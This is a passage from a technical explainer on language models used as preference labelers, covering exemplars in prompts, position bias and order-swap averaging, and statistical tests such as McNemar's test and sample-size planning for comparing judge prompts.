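An accuracy of 4.5% on fluency is much worse than guessing, so Claude was evidently using the scale differently from the annotators. Van den Burg and colleagues also tried a simple correction, using up to 100 human labels per task to learn which human score each of the model's scores usually corresponded to, then converting the model's scores. This raised accuracy on fluency to about 80% for all three models, probably because people had given most of the summaries the same score. One exemplar per score shows the model what each score looks like, but not that one score is far more common than the rest.

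A preference labeler doesn't have this problem because it only has to answer 1 or 2. The task most like preference labeling is LLMBar, in which a model picks the response that follows an instruction better. All three models did worse on it with examples in the prompt, and without examples the translated scores were no more accurate than the original ones. We can therefore infer little about pairwise comparisons from the study's largest gains.

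Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the examples made some prompts too long or complex to follow. They didn't test the same prompts with fewer examples, which would have helped confirm this.

### Dozens of exemplars

If a few examples misrepresent the task, dozens might represent it better. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 school mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10, with up to 512 examples in the prompt.

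Without examples in the prompt, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed when it rated the same answers again. Its ratings became more consistent with more examples, up to about 128. Adding questions and answers without ratings hardly helped, so the improvement didn't come from the longer prompt. GPT-4o also preferred the explanations it had written with many examples to those it had written without any.

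But the ratings in the exemplars came from a model. GPT-4o may have become more consistent simply because it had more of these ratings to imitate, and it also judged its own explanations. Song and colleagues didn't compare the new ratings with human ones, so their study doesn't show that many-shot prompts raise agreement with people. It does show that a model can use far more than the eight exemplars that hurt PaLM 2. No known study has tested whether putting dozens of human-labelled pairs in the prompt raises agreement for a model from 2026.

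### Predicting one person's choices

Examples may be more useful when the aim is to predict a particular person's judgements, because a general-purpose model otherwise has no information about that person's taste. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers took examples from 40 of these and tested the models on the other 60.

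The four models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models matched the individual annotator, averaged over models and types of example. Guessing among the three options would match the annotator about 33% of the time.

| Exemplars from the same annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
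| 1 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| 8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first four examples. A single example did slightly worse than none, perhaps because the labels can't be balanced with only one.

He and colleagues then replaced each annotator's examples with other people's. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models had been learning something about the individual annotator from the examples.

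Accuracy also depended on what the exemplars contained. After judging, the annotators had watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. Exemplars with these explanations gave an average accuracy of 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness, compared with 48.9% and 50.1% for bare labels. Adding records of what the annotators had clicked on and for how long made the predictions worse. With eight explained exemplars, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points above its score without any.

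Despite these gains, the average exemplar prompt did about as well as always guessing an annotator's most frequent label, with no significant difference between the two. On pairs where the annotator had disagreed with the majority, the models matched the annotator 36% to 37% of the time. As He and colleagues point out, always following the majority would score zero on these pairs. Random guessing, however, would score about a third.

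He and colleagues chose their examples at random. As a next step, they suggest using software to retrieve the labelled pairs most similar to the pair being judged. A question about medication would then come with examples about medication. This might show the model the annotator's standard for similar cases, but it could also give the model more irrelevant details to copy.

### How to run a fair test

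A fair test compares prompts with and without exemplars, using the same preamble and test pairs. Half of the exemplars should have the label 1 and half the label 2, in mixed order, and the preferred responses shouldn't all be longer or more polite than the rejected ones. With a single exemplar, the researcher can run the prompt twice, the second time swapping the exemplar's two responses and changing its label to match. The researcher also needs to run each test pair with its responses in both orders.

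Testing one set of examples isn't enough to show whether examples help. Ahmad and colleagues tried five examples, one at a time, on their first video dataset, and the share of accepted answers ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Some of this spread arose because the model that answered the questions was also given the examples. Still, the most favourable example raised the share by 16.1 points over the prompt without examples, while the average gain was 5.9 points and could have been due to chance. Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four random sets and reporting the average and standard deviation alongside the result without examples.

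This means testing needs more runs, since five sets of exemplars take five times as many as the prompt without any. Song and colleagues used fewer runs by drawing new exemplars for every test pair. One pass then averages over many draws, but it doesn't show how bad an unlucky set can be.

The exemplars must also come from outside the test set, and removing identical pairs doesn't guarantee this. The same Reddit post can appear in several pairs with different summaries, and Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies at every turn, so one conversation can also yield several pairs. An exemplar could reveal which summary people preferred for a post that is also in the test set. Keeping all pairs from the same post or conversation on one side of the split prevents this. This matters most with retrieval, because a search for the most similar pair will find these near-duplicates.

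## How does the order of the two responses change the label, and how is that corrected?

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 judge every pair twice to correct for position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

### Measuring the bias

The usual test for position bias is to label each pair twice, swapping the order of the two responses the second time. A labeler that judges by content and answers "1" when response A comes first should answer "2" after the swap, because A is now second. If it answers "1" again, it has picked the same position but a different response. The standard measure of position bias is the share of pairs on which the labeler picks the same position both times.

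Lee and colleagues measured it on the Reddit summaries, using the detailed preamble with a request for a rationale.

| Labeler | Picked the same position twice | Of these, picked the first | Of these, picked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | 94% | 6% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | 9% | 91% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 56% | 1% | 99% |

The last two columns help distinguish position bias from random answering. A labeler that answered at random would also pick the same position twice on about half of the pairs, but it would pick the first and the second equally often. When PaLM 2 Extra Small picked the same position twice, it almost always picked the second, so it preferred whichever summary came last on about 55% of all pairs.

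Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more by content because they are more capable. Within one family of models, the direction of the bias also changed with size, so a developer can't assume that a new labeler will favour the first response.

The measure depends on the pairs as well as the model, because a clear difference in quality can outweigh a model's preference for a position. This test used only summaries where the annotator had been confident, so the same models would probably have contradicted themselves more often on the full collection.

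It also treats a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 the same as a shift from 0.99 to 0.01. Wang and colleagues instead measured how far the label moved. On RewardBench, without a rationale, the swap moved GPT-4o's label by 0.09 on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.33. Their prompt told both models not to let the order influence the decision. They didn't test a prompt without that instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the effect, but it clearly didn't remove it.

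### Averaging the two orders

Order-swap averaging takes two runs for each pair. Here is an invented example:

1. The labeler reads A as response 1 and B as response 2. It gives "1" a probability of 0.70, so A gets 0.70.
2. The labeler reads B as response 1 and A as response 2. It gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.40. A is now response 2, so A gets 0.40.
3. The average for A is 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for B.

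Both responses did better in first place, but A got 0.70 there and B only 0.60, so A wins.

The second step is easy to get wrong in code. Averaging the probability of "1" over both runs gives 0.65, which measures only the labeler's bias toward the first position but can be mistaken for a reasonable soft label for A.

### When the average picks the right response

A simple model shows why this works. Let d be the log-odds of A over B without any position bias, which is the gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose that coming first adds a constant b to a response's log-odds. The log-odds of A are then d + b when A comes first and d − b when B does, and the averaged label for A is

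$$P(A) = \frac{\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)}{2}$$

The labeler should choose A exactly when d is positive. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), we can replace σ(d − b) with 1 − σ(b − d). The average is then above one half when σ(d + b) is greater than σ(b − d). Because σ is increasing, this means d + b > b − d, which simplifies to d > 0 whatever the value of b.

Position bias does change the averaged soft label. With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the two runs give A probabilities of 0.802 and 0.354, which average 0.578, compared with an unbiased value of 0.599. With b = 3, the average falls to 0.518. Position bias therefore makes the labeler look less sure, and a reward model trained on these labels learns a smaller difference in score between the two responses.

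Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this distortion. In the first example, the log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6. Their average is 0.4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.599. Both methods always choose the same response, so the difference matters only when training on soft labels. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

Two hard labels would have done worse, because the labeler chooses A in one order and B in the other. That counts as a tie, even though the labeler slightly prefers A.

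The proof holds only if b is the same in both orders, which isn't guaranteed with a real labeler. Suppose that d is still 0.4, but coming first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A and 1.5 to the log-odds of B. The log-odds of A are then 0.9 when A is first and −1.1 when B is first. The average probability of A is 0.480, so the labeler wrongly chooses B. The effect of order could easily differ like this when the labeler writes a rationale, because it may write a different argument in each order.

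### What the alternatives do to reported agreement

The alternative that uses the least compute is to run each pair once, in a random order. If the labeler would pick the same position in either order, the label is random and is right half the time.

The order of the two responses has to be random. Many datasets store the preferred response first, and if a script keeps that order, favouring the first position will raise a labeler's measured agreement with human judgements.

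Other methods run both orders but use only the choices. When the two choices conflict, the developer can drop the pair or call it a tie.

The next table estimates how each method would have changed the agreement figures for PaLM 2, in per cent. Only the first row comes from the paper. The other rows assume that averaging matched the annotator on half of the conflicting pairs.

| Method | Large | Small | Extra Small |
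|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both orders (reported) | 78.0 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| One random order | 78.0 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Conflicting pairs dropped | 84.1 | 80.1 | 78.9 |
| Conflicting pairs tied, ties count as wrong | 69.0 | 63.3 | 34.7 |
| One order, preferred summary always first | 85.9 | 65.2 | 35.3 |
| One order, preferred summary always second | 70.1 | 82.4 | 90.1 |

PaLM 2 Extra Small could have scored anywhere from 35% to 90% with the same judgements of the summaries. In the last row, it scores 20 points higher than the largest model.

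Dropping conflicting pairs is the method most likely to mislead, because it sounds like ordinary quality control. If averaging does no better than a coin toss on those pairs, dropping them would raise the smallest model's score by 16 points and shrink its gap to the largest from 15 points to 5, because it removes the pairs the smallest model can't judge. It would also leave that model with only 44% of its pairs. If averaging were right on 60% of the conflicting pairs, the increase would be smaller, and the smallest model would score 66% after dropping. A paper that drops pairs should report how many, and should compare two labelers only on pairs that both kept.

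Calling a conflicting pair a tie keeps it in the count, but the result depends on how the developer scores ties. If a tie is worth half a point, the average result is the same as from running each pair once in a random order. If it is worth nothing, every conflicting pair counts as wrong, including those the labeler would have got right in a single run.

Another option is calibration, which means estimating the bias b and subtracting it. A developer runs a few hundred pairs in both orders and estimates b by averaging half the difference between each pair's two log-odds. After that, each new pair needs only one run. In the example with 0.70 and 0.40, b is 0.63. Subtracting it from the first run's log-odds of 0.85 leaves 0.22, or a soft label of 0.555. Because b is an average, it may be wrong for a particular pair. The estimate also applies only to one model and one prompt.

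*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), an early paper on position bias, uses "calibration" in a different sense. Its "balanced position calibration" averages a judge's scores over both orders. This is order-swap averaging applied to scores, so it still requires running the judge twice.

A different prompt can also make the labeler less biased in the first place. When Wang and colleagues had Llama score both responses in one prompt instead of choosing between them, swapping their order moved its label by 0.16 instead of 0.33. GPT-4o's label was already less sensitive to order, and its shift fell from 0.09 to 0.08.

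### Combining before or after the labeler chooses

Wang and colleagues tested how much information is lost by making a hard choice for each order before combining the results. Their prompt allowed three answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. In one version, they took the most likely answer from each order and then combined the two answers. In the other, they averaged the probabilities from the two orders and then took the most likely answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with half a point for a tie.

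| Labeler | RewardBench: choose, then combine | RewardBench: combine, then choose | MT-Bench: choose, then combine | MT-Bench: combine, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with rationale | 56.7 | 73.1 | 57.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rationale | 52.4 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o, with rationale | 88.1 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, no rationale | 89.3 | 90.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

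With hard choices, Llama did little better than guessing because its two answers conflicted so often that many pairs ended as ties. Its probabilities still contained a useful preference. The averaged label gained 16.4 points on RewardBench, so it must have been right on at least about 66% of the ties, the share needed if every pair had been a tie. The coin-toss assumption behind the PaLM 2 estimates can therefore be too pessimistic, at least for some small models. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted less often, and averaging gained it at most one point.

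Combining first can increase the error if the developer then keeps only the winner, because a wrong winner is a bigger error than a tie. For Llama's labels with a rationale on RewardBench, the mean squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. When Wang and colleagues kept a graded preference instead, the error was 0.222 and accuracy was 73.2%.

When each order's answer was a graded preference, accuracy was 73.2% whether they combined the orders before or after computing it. Accuracy was lower when they reduced each order to a single answer before combining them. This suggests a slightly different reading from their conclusion that accuracy depends mostly on when the two orders are combined.

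The tie option accounted for part of Llama's sensitivity to response order. Swapping the responses moved its label by 0.36 on average when the prompt offered two answers, and by 0.68 when it also allowed a tie. Accuracy was also slightly higher with two answers (74.2%), so it is probably better to omit the tie option when a preference labeler must output 1 or 2.

### Swapping in a comparison of nine strategies

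A developer who can see only the text of the judge's answer cannot average probabilities. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in this setting, using five judges from 2024 and 2025. One was to run both orders and call the pair a tie if the verdicts differed.

The test sets were 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs a tie, and 200 from LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. A tie counted as correct only if the human label was also a tie. All figures are percentages.

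| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, one order | Both orders | MT-Bench ties, one order | Both orders | LLMBar agreement, one order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 3 | 14 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 24 | 33 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 4 | 21 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 4 | 17 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 4 | 13 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

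Swapping helped every judge a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, so Soumik advises against it when one response is clearly better. The scoring of ties explains much of this pattern. On MT-Bench, four of the judges declared far fewer ties than people did, so the extra ties from swapping had a fair chance of being correct. On LLMBar, every extra tie was an error. The advice therefore applies to the tie rule, and the results don't show that averaging probabilities would hurt on such data.

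Soumik also calls position bias "negligible" in all five judges, based on 50 pairs in which the two responses were identical and the judge could declare a tie. The share of verdicts for the first response minus the share for the second never exceeded 0.04. But identical texts are easy to recognise, so the test provides little evidence about pairs that differ slightly in quality, where a preference for one position can decide the label.

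The LLMBar results suggest that order still mattered. If the better response came first about half the time, a single run is right on about half of the pairs where the judge reverses its verdict when the order is swapped, while the tie rule is right on none of them. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would therefore mean that it reversed its verdict on roughly 22% of the pairs. The same calculation gives 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages estimate what Soumik calls "position sensitivity", meaning how often a verdict changes with the order, which Soumik distinguishes from position bias.

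The best strategy on MT-Bench combined swapping with a rubric and a request for reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%. Soumik explains that a stronger prompt makes the two verdicts agree more often, which leaves fewer ties than swapping alone. The published counts support this only for Claude, whose ties fell from 33% to 12%. With the combined strategy, the two Gemini models and Llama had more ties, and GPT-4o had the same number.

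These experiments ran between April and June 2025, so they don't cover models from 2026, and comparable swap figures for those are hard to find. Soumik cites *JudgeSense*, a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu, which found that eight of nine judges always answered "A" when comparing two responses. Until someone publishes figures for a newer model, the safe course is to swap the two responses in a few hundred pairs and count how often the label changes.

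### Why a prompt comparison needs the swap

Position bias can also make one prompt seem to produce better judgements than another. Suppose two prompts lead a labeler to judge the content of every pair the same way, but the first also makes it favour one position. On 30% of the pairs, the responses are so close that this bias decides the label. Without the bias, the labeler would match the human on 70% of these pairs.

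If the developer runs each pair once in a random order, the first prompt gets 50% of the close pairs right and the second gets 70%. Over the whole test, the second prompt leads by 6 points. If the developer averages both orders and the bias is constant, both prompts get 70% of the close pairs right. The lead disappears because the second prompt's only advantage was a smaller bias, which averaging cancels.

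Six points is more than twice the largest gain from any prompt in the PaLM 2 grid. Lee and colleagues averaged both orders for every prompt, so a constant bias can't explain their gains. But they measured the bias with only one prompt, so we don't know how much it varied across the others.

There is some evidence that a model's position bias can vary a lot between setups. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Llama with the official annotation guidelines of another preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and found severe position bias in both. GPT-4o had been fairly stable with their usual prompt. The dataset changed along with the prompt, so the guidelines may not be the cause, but a developer who tested a long preamble like this in only one order could easily have mistaken the position bias for poor judgement.

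### The cost of the second run

Running the prompt in both orders roughly doubles the price of a label. At the GPT-4 rates that Lee and colleagues used ($0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written), a label cost 2.9 cents with one order and 5.7 cents with both.

A human label cost 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The model would have been about 23 times cheaper than a person if it had labeled each pair in only one order, and is about 12 times cheaper when averaging over both. For all 92,000 summary comparisons, running the second order would have added about $2,600, while human labels would have cost about $62,000.

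The second run can take less computation than the first, because the preamble and the post come before the summaries and are identical in both orders. Software that keeps the processed text in memory only has to reprocess the summaries.

A developer can also skip the second run when the first favors one response by more than position could account for. For example, if position never adds more than 2 to the log-odds, a pair with log-odds of 3 in the first order will keep the same winner after averaging the two runs. This works only for labels produced without a rationale. After writing a rationale, a labeler tends to give one response a probability close to 1 in every pair, even when it would pick the other response if the order were swapped.

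## Is a gain of one or two percentage points real?

With Lee and colleagues' best prompt for summaries, the model agreed with the annotators on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 76.1% for their base prompt. This gain of 1.9 points is probably too large to be due only to which pairs happened to be sampled. It is probably also somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best of eleven prompts using the same pairs they scored it on. They also tried only one wording of each prompt, so the result is better evidence about these two wordings than about detailed preambles and reasoning in general.

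### The standard error of an agreement figure

A different sample of Reddit posts would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from sample to sample. For an agreement of p on n independent pairs, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 3,500 pairs, the middle of the study's range, the standard error is 0.72 percentage points for the base prompt and 0.70 for the best one.

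If each prompt had labelled a separate sample, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.72² + 0.70²), or about 1.0 points, and the gain would be 1.89 standard errors. The usual threshold is 1.96, which the gap between two equally good prompts would exceed only 5% of the time. The gain falls just short, though it would have just passed with 4,000 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

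But the model labelled the same pairs with both prompts, so this is the wrong test. If a sample happens to contain many hard pairs, both agreement figures fall and the difference between them changes much less.

### Comparing two prompts on the same pairs

The right test starts from a two-by-two table. The invented table below matches the published percentages, assuming there are 3,500 pairs and the two prompts lead to different labels for 20% of them.

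| | Best prompt agrees with the human | Best prompt disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt agrees with the human | 2,347 | 317 | 2,664 |
| Base prompt disagrees | 383 | 453 | 836 |
| Total | 2,730 | 770 | 3,500 |

The two prompts are both right or both wrong on 2,800 of these pairs, so the whole gain comes from the other 700. The best prompt is right on 383 of those and the other prompt on 317. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 700 pairs would be like a coin flip, and the best prompt would be right on about 350, with a standard deviation of 13. The actual 383 is 2.5 standard deviations above 350.

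This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. If b is the number of pairs that only the new prompt gets right and c the number that only the old prompt gets right, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The gain means that b − c is about 66 pairs, but b + c could vary widely. The next table shows how the p-value depends on b + c. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two prompts were equally good.

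| Pairs labelled differently | Only the best prompt right | Only the base prompt right | Standard error of the gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 208 | 142 | 0.53 points | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 383 | 317 | 0.76 points | 0.013 |
| 30% | 558 | 492 | 0.93 points | 0.042 |

Lee and colleagues tested other results for significance, including their position-bias figures, but their table of prompts gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of pairs labelled differently under two prompts. They could have counted those pairs from the two sets of model labels, without human labels.

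The share of pairs that the model labels differently under the two prompts is missing, but it can be narrowed down. The gain passes the 5% significance threshold if that share is below about 32%. The share would be about 35% if the mistakes under the two prompts were unrelated. The same model should make many of the same mistakes under both prompts, so the true share is probably well below 35%.

The 2.7-point gain on harmless dialogue passes the same test no matter how many pairs the prompts label differently. The 1.3-point gain on helpful dialogue passes only if they label fewer than about 15% of the pairs differently, which is much less certain.

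*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test on samples of 10 to 100 matched pairs. It advises against the "exact" version, which is so conservative that it misses real differences. In one of its medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact version gave a p-value of 0.053 and the formula above gave 0.033. The paper recommends a compromise called the mid-p test, which gave 0.035. With hundreds of differing pairs, the choice of version makes little difference.

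A bigger concern is that the pairs may not be independent, because one Reddit post can appear in several of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this. To compute one, a developer subtracts the average score difference from each pair's score difference, adds up the results within each post, and squares each post's total. The developer then sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides it by the number of pairs.

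Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another with about three per passage. In the example where the prompts differ on 20% of pairs, the 1.9-point gain would miss the threshold if the standard error were about 27% larger.

### The best of eleven prompts

McNemar's test assumes that the two prompts were chosen before seeing the results, but Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts and reported how far the best one beat the base prompt.

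Picking the highest score favours prompts that were lucky on this sample. If all eleven prompts were equally good, and any two of them gave different labels on 20% of the pairs, the luck specific to each prompt would have a standard deviation of 0.53 points, which is 0.76 divided by √2. The highest of eleven random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring prompt would therefore beat the base prompt by an average of 1.59 × 0.53, or about 0.85 points, by chance.

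| Pairs labelled differently | Average lead of the best of eleven equal prompts | Chance of a lead of at least 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 points | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.85 points | 4% |
| 30% | 1.04 points | 12% |

Without selection, the chance of a lead of 1.9 points in the middle row would be about 0.6%. Selection makes the gain on summaries weaker evidence than the paired test alone suggests, but luck still isn't the most likely explanation unless the prompts differed on a large share of the pairs.

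The assumption that all eleven prompts are equally good is also too pessimistic. The prompt with eight exemplars was never likely to score highest, and chance inflates the top score less when fewer prompts could plausibly achieve it. Reasoning and the detailed preamble each raised agreement on summaries in all four matched comparisons. These eight results aren't independent, because the comparisons share the same pairs, but the pattern is hard to explain as one lucky score.

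We can tell much less from the sample about which of the top prompts is best. The second-best prompt, the base preamble with reasoning, scored 77.5%, agreeing with the human judgements on about 17 fewer pairs than the best one. Even if the two prompts produced different labels for only 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the gap would be 0.53 points, slightly more than the gap itself.

Selection causes the same problem on leaderboards. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a report that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, and published only the top score. Messing used 4,676 Arena comparisons to estimate how much a developer could gain this way. When one language model with one prompt did the judging, the expected gain was 56 points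 on the Elo rating scale, a lead that corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the expected gain to 32 points.

To avoid this problem, the developer can choose the prompt on one set of pairs, then compare it with the base prompt once on a held-out set. Any luck that raised the chosen prompt's score on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. As with exemplars, all pairs from the same post have to be in the same set.

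Splitting the 3,500 pairs in half would make the estimated gain less precise. If the prompts differ on 20% of the pairs, the standard error on the held-out half is 1.07 points, so a gain of 1.9 points would no longer be statistically significant. A fresh sample would be better, and unused pairs were available because Lee and colleagues had used only 15% of the training pairs for summaries. At their estimate of 5.7 cents per label, running the two finalists on another 3,500 pairs would have cost at most about $400 with GPT-4. Held-out pairs must not be used to choose a prompt, so a developer who tries a twelfth prompt on them needs new pairs.

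### Running the same judge again

A labeler that samples its text can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) measured this by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1.0. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one.

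The average flip rate was 13.6%, but each judge had a flip rate of zero on about a third of the 29 questions and above 20% on 8 of them. With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process each request. However, the study also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so position bias could have caused some of the flips at either temperature. The pairs were unusually close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so ordinary pairs should flip less.

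Yagubyan warns that about 14 of 100 verdicts would change if someone ran a benchmark again. The effect on the total is smaller, because some verdicts change in one response's favour and some in the other's. If every verdict had a 13.6% chance of flipping, agreement with the human labels would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points over 100 pairs and about 0.6 points over 3,500 pairs, which is still a third of the gain on summaries.

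McNemar's test accounts for this kind of noise, since random flips add to the number of pairs that the two prompts label differently. To reduce the noise, a developer can run each pair several times and take the majority label. In Yagubyan's data, the majority label from 11 runs matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single run. On questions with a flip rate of 10% or more, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure the judge's consistency, not its agreement with people.

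Extra runs can't remove the noise from the choice of pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. Comparing two systems on the same questions reduces the data noise. When prediction noise is larger, this can reveal differences several times smaller.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs. Suppose a model picks the human's choice 40% of the time on some pair. At a temperature of 0 it will always pick the other response, so its average score on that pair falls from 0.4 to 0. The verdict stops varying between runs, but the scores vary more from pair to pair. In Miller's example, where such probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples, which leaves the total variance the same as for a single run at the normal temperature.

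When the labeler answers without a rationale, it is better to read its probabilities and score each pair by the probability it gives to the response humans preferred, for example 0.4. This removes the random variation from sampling and needs no extra runs. The average of these scores differs slightly from agreement because it doesn't round the probabilities to a single choice.

Lee and colleagues computed labels from the model's probabilities and had it generate rationales at a temperature of 0, so a second run should have given nearly the same agreement, 78.0%. Each label would still have depended on a single rationale for each order of the two responses.

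### Rewording the same prompt

Testing on more pairs doesn't reduce the variation caused by a prompt's wording. Anyone claiming that detailed preambles beat short ones needs to know whether a detailed preamble written by someone else would also have done better.

Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt and ran both versions on 10 of the questions, 20 times for each judge. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, because when a judge is nearly evenly split on a question, the most common verdict in 20 runs could change even with the same prompt. Yagubyan didn't compare two sets of runs of the same prompt to check this. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

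*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the effect of wording can be small. The researchers gave seven models exam questions with 12 differently worded prompts. When software compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. When another language model read and marked Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The researchers conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring methods.

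That study varied the prompts given to the models being tested but not the judge's prompt, so it can't show how stable a preference labeler is. Its results are also less reassuring for Lee and colleagues' method, which relies on log-probabilities, like the scoring that varied most.

A confidence interval that ignores prompt wording becomes less reliable as the sample grows. Messing had three judges score the Arena comparisons with five versions of the prompt, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, an ordinary 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around the result for that one combination, which differed from the average.

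The same can happen in the running example. Suppose that rewording a prompt without changing its content shifts agreement with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This adds 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points, to the uncertainty about two kinds of prompt when a study tries one wording of each. If the two prompts differ on 20% of the pairs, the total standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.76^2 + 0.71^2} \approx 1.04$$

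and the gain of 1.9 points no longer passes. Even with a million pairs, the standard error would stay above 0.7. With five wordings of each prompt, it would fall to about 0.8 on the same 3,500 pairs, and the gain would pass again.

A developer who only wants to use one of the two exact prompts can ignore this extra term. But if several wordings are available, averaging the labels they produce may also improve the labels. In Messing's test, averaging over the five prompts and three judges raised agreement with individual human votes from 68.3% to 69.6% when the judges chose between two responses, and from 67.0% to 72.5% when they rated responses on a scale. The test doesn't show how much of each gain came from the prompts, and in the study's other comparisons the choice of judge usually mattered more than the prompt.

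### How many pairs a test needs

A developer can work out the necessary sample size before running anything. Let δ be the true gain and q the share of pairs that the two prompts label differently. Miller's general formula for paired comparisons then becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{q - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. The last column shows how many pairs each prompt needs if the prompts label separate samples and agreement starts at 76%.

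| True gain | 10% labelled differently | 20% labelled differently | 30% labelled differently | Separate samples, pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 | 28,200 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 | 6,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 | 1,060 |

The calculations in the table assume that the pairs are independent, that each prompt is run once per pair, and that a single comparison, planned in advance, is made. They apply to two exact prompts and don't account for the effect of rewording them. They also treat the human labels as fixed, although annotators often disagree with each other.

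Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A few hundred pairs can be enough to detect a 5-point gain, but not a 1-point gain. If two prompts give different labels on 20% of 3,500 pairs, a true gain of 1.9 points would be statistically significant only about 71% of the time. A study of this size that finds no significant difference therefore hasn't shown that the two prompts are equally good.

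If the human labels don't exist yet, the paired design also makes them cheaper to collect. Pairs on which both prompts give the same label can't affect the difference in agreement, so people only need to label the rest. To detect a 1-point gain when the prompts differ on 20% of the pairs, the model has to label about 15,700 pairs with each prompt, and people have to label about 3,100. At 67 cents each, the human labels cost about $2,100 instead of $10,500. These labels are enough to tell which prompt agrees with people more often and by how much, but measuring either prompt's overall agreement requires human labels on a random sample of all the pairs.

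## What does agreement mean when people disagree with each other?

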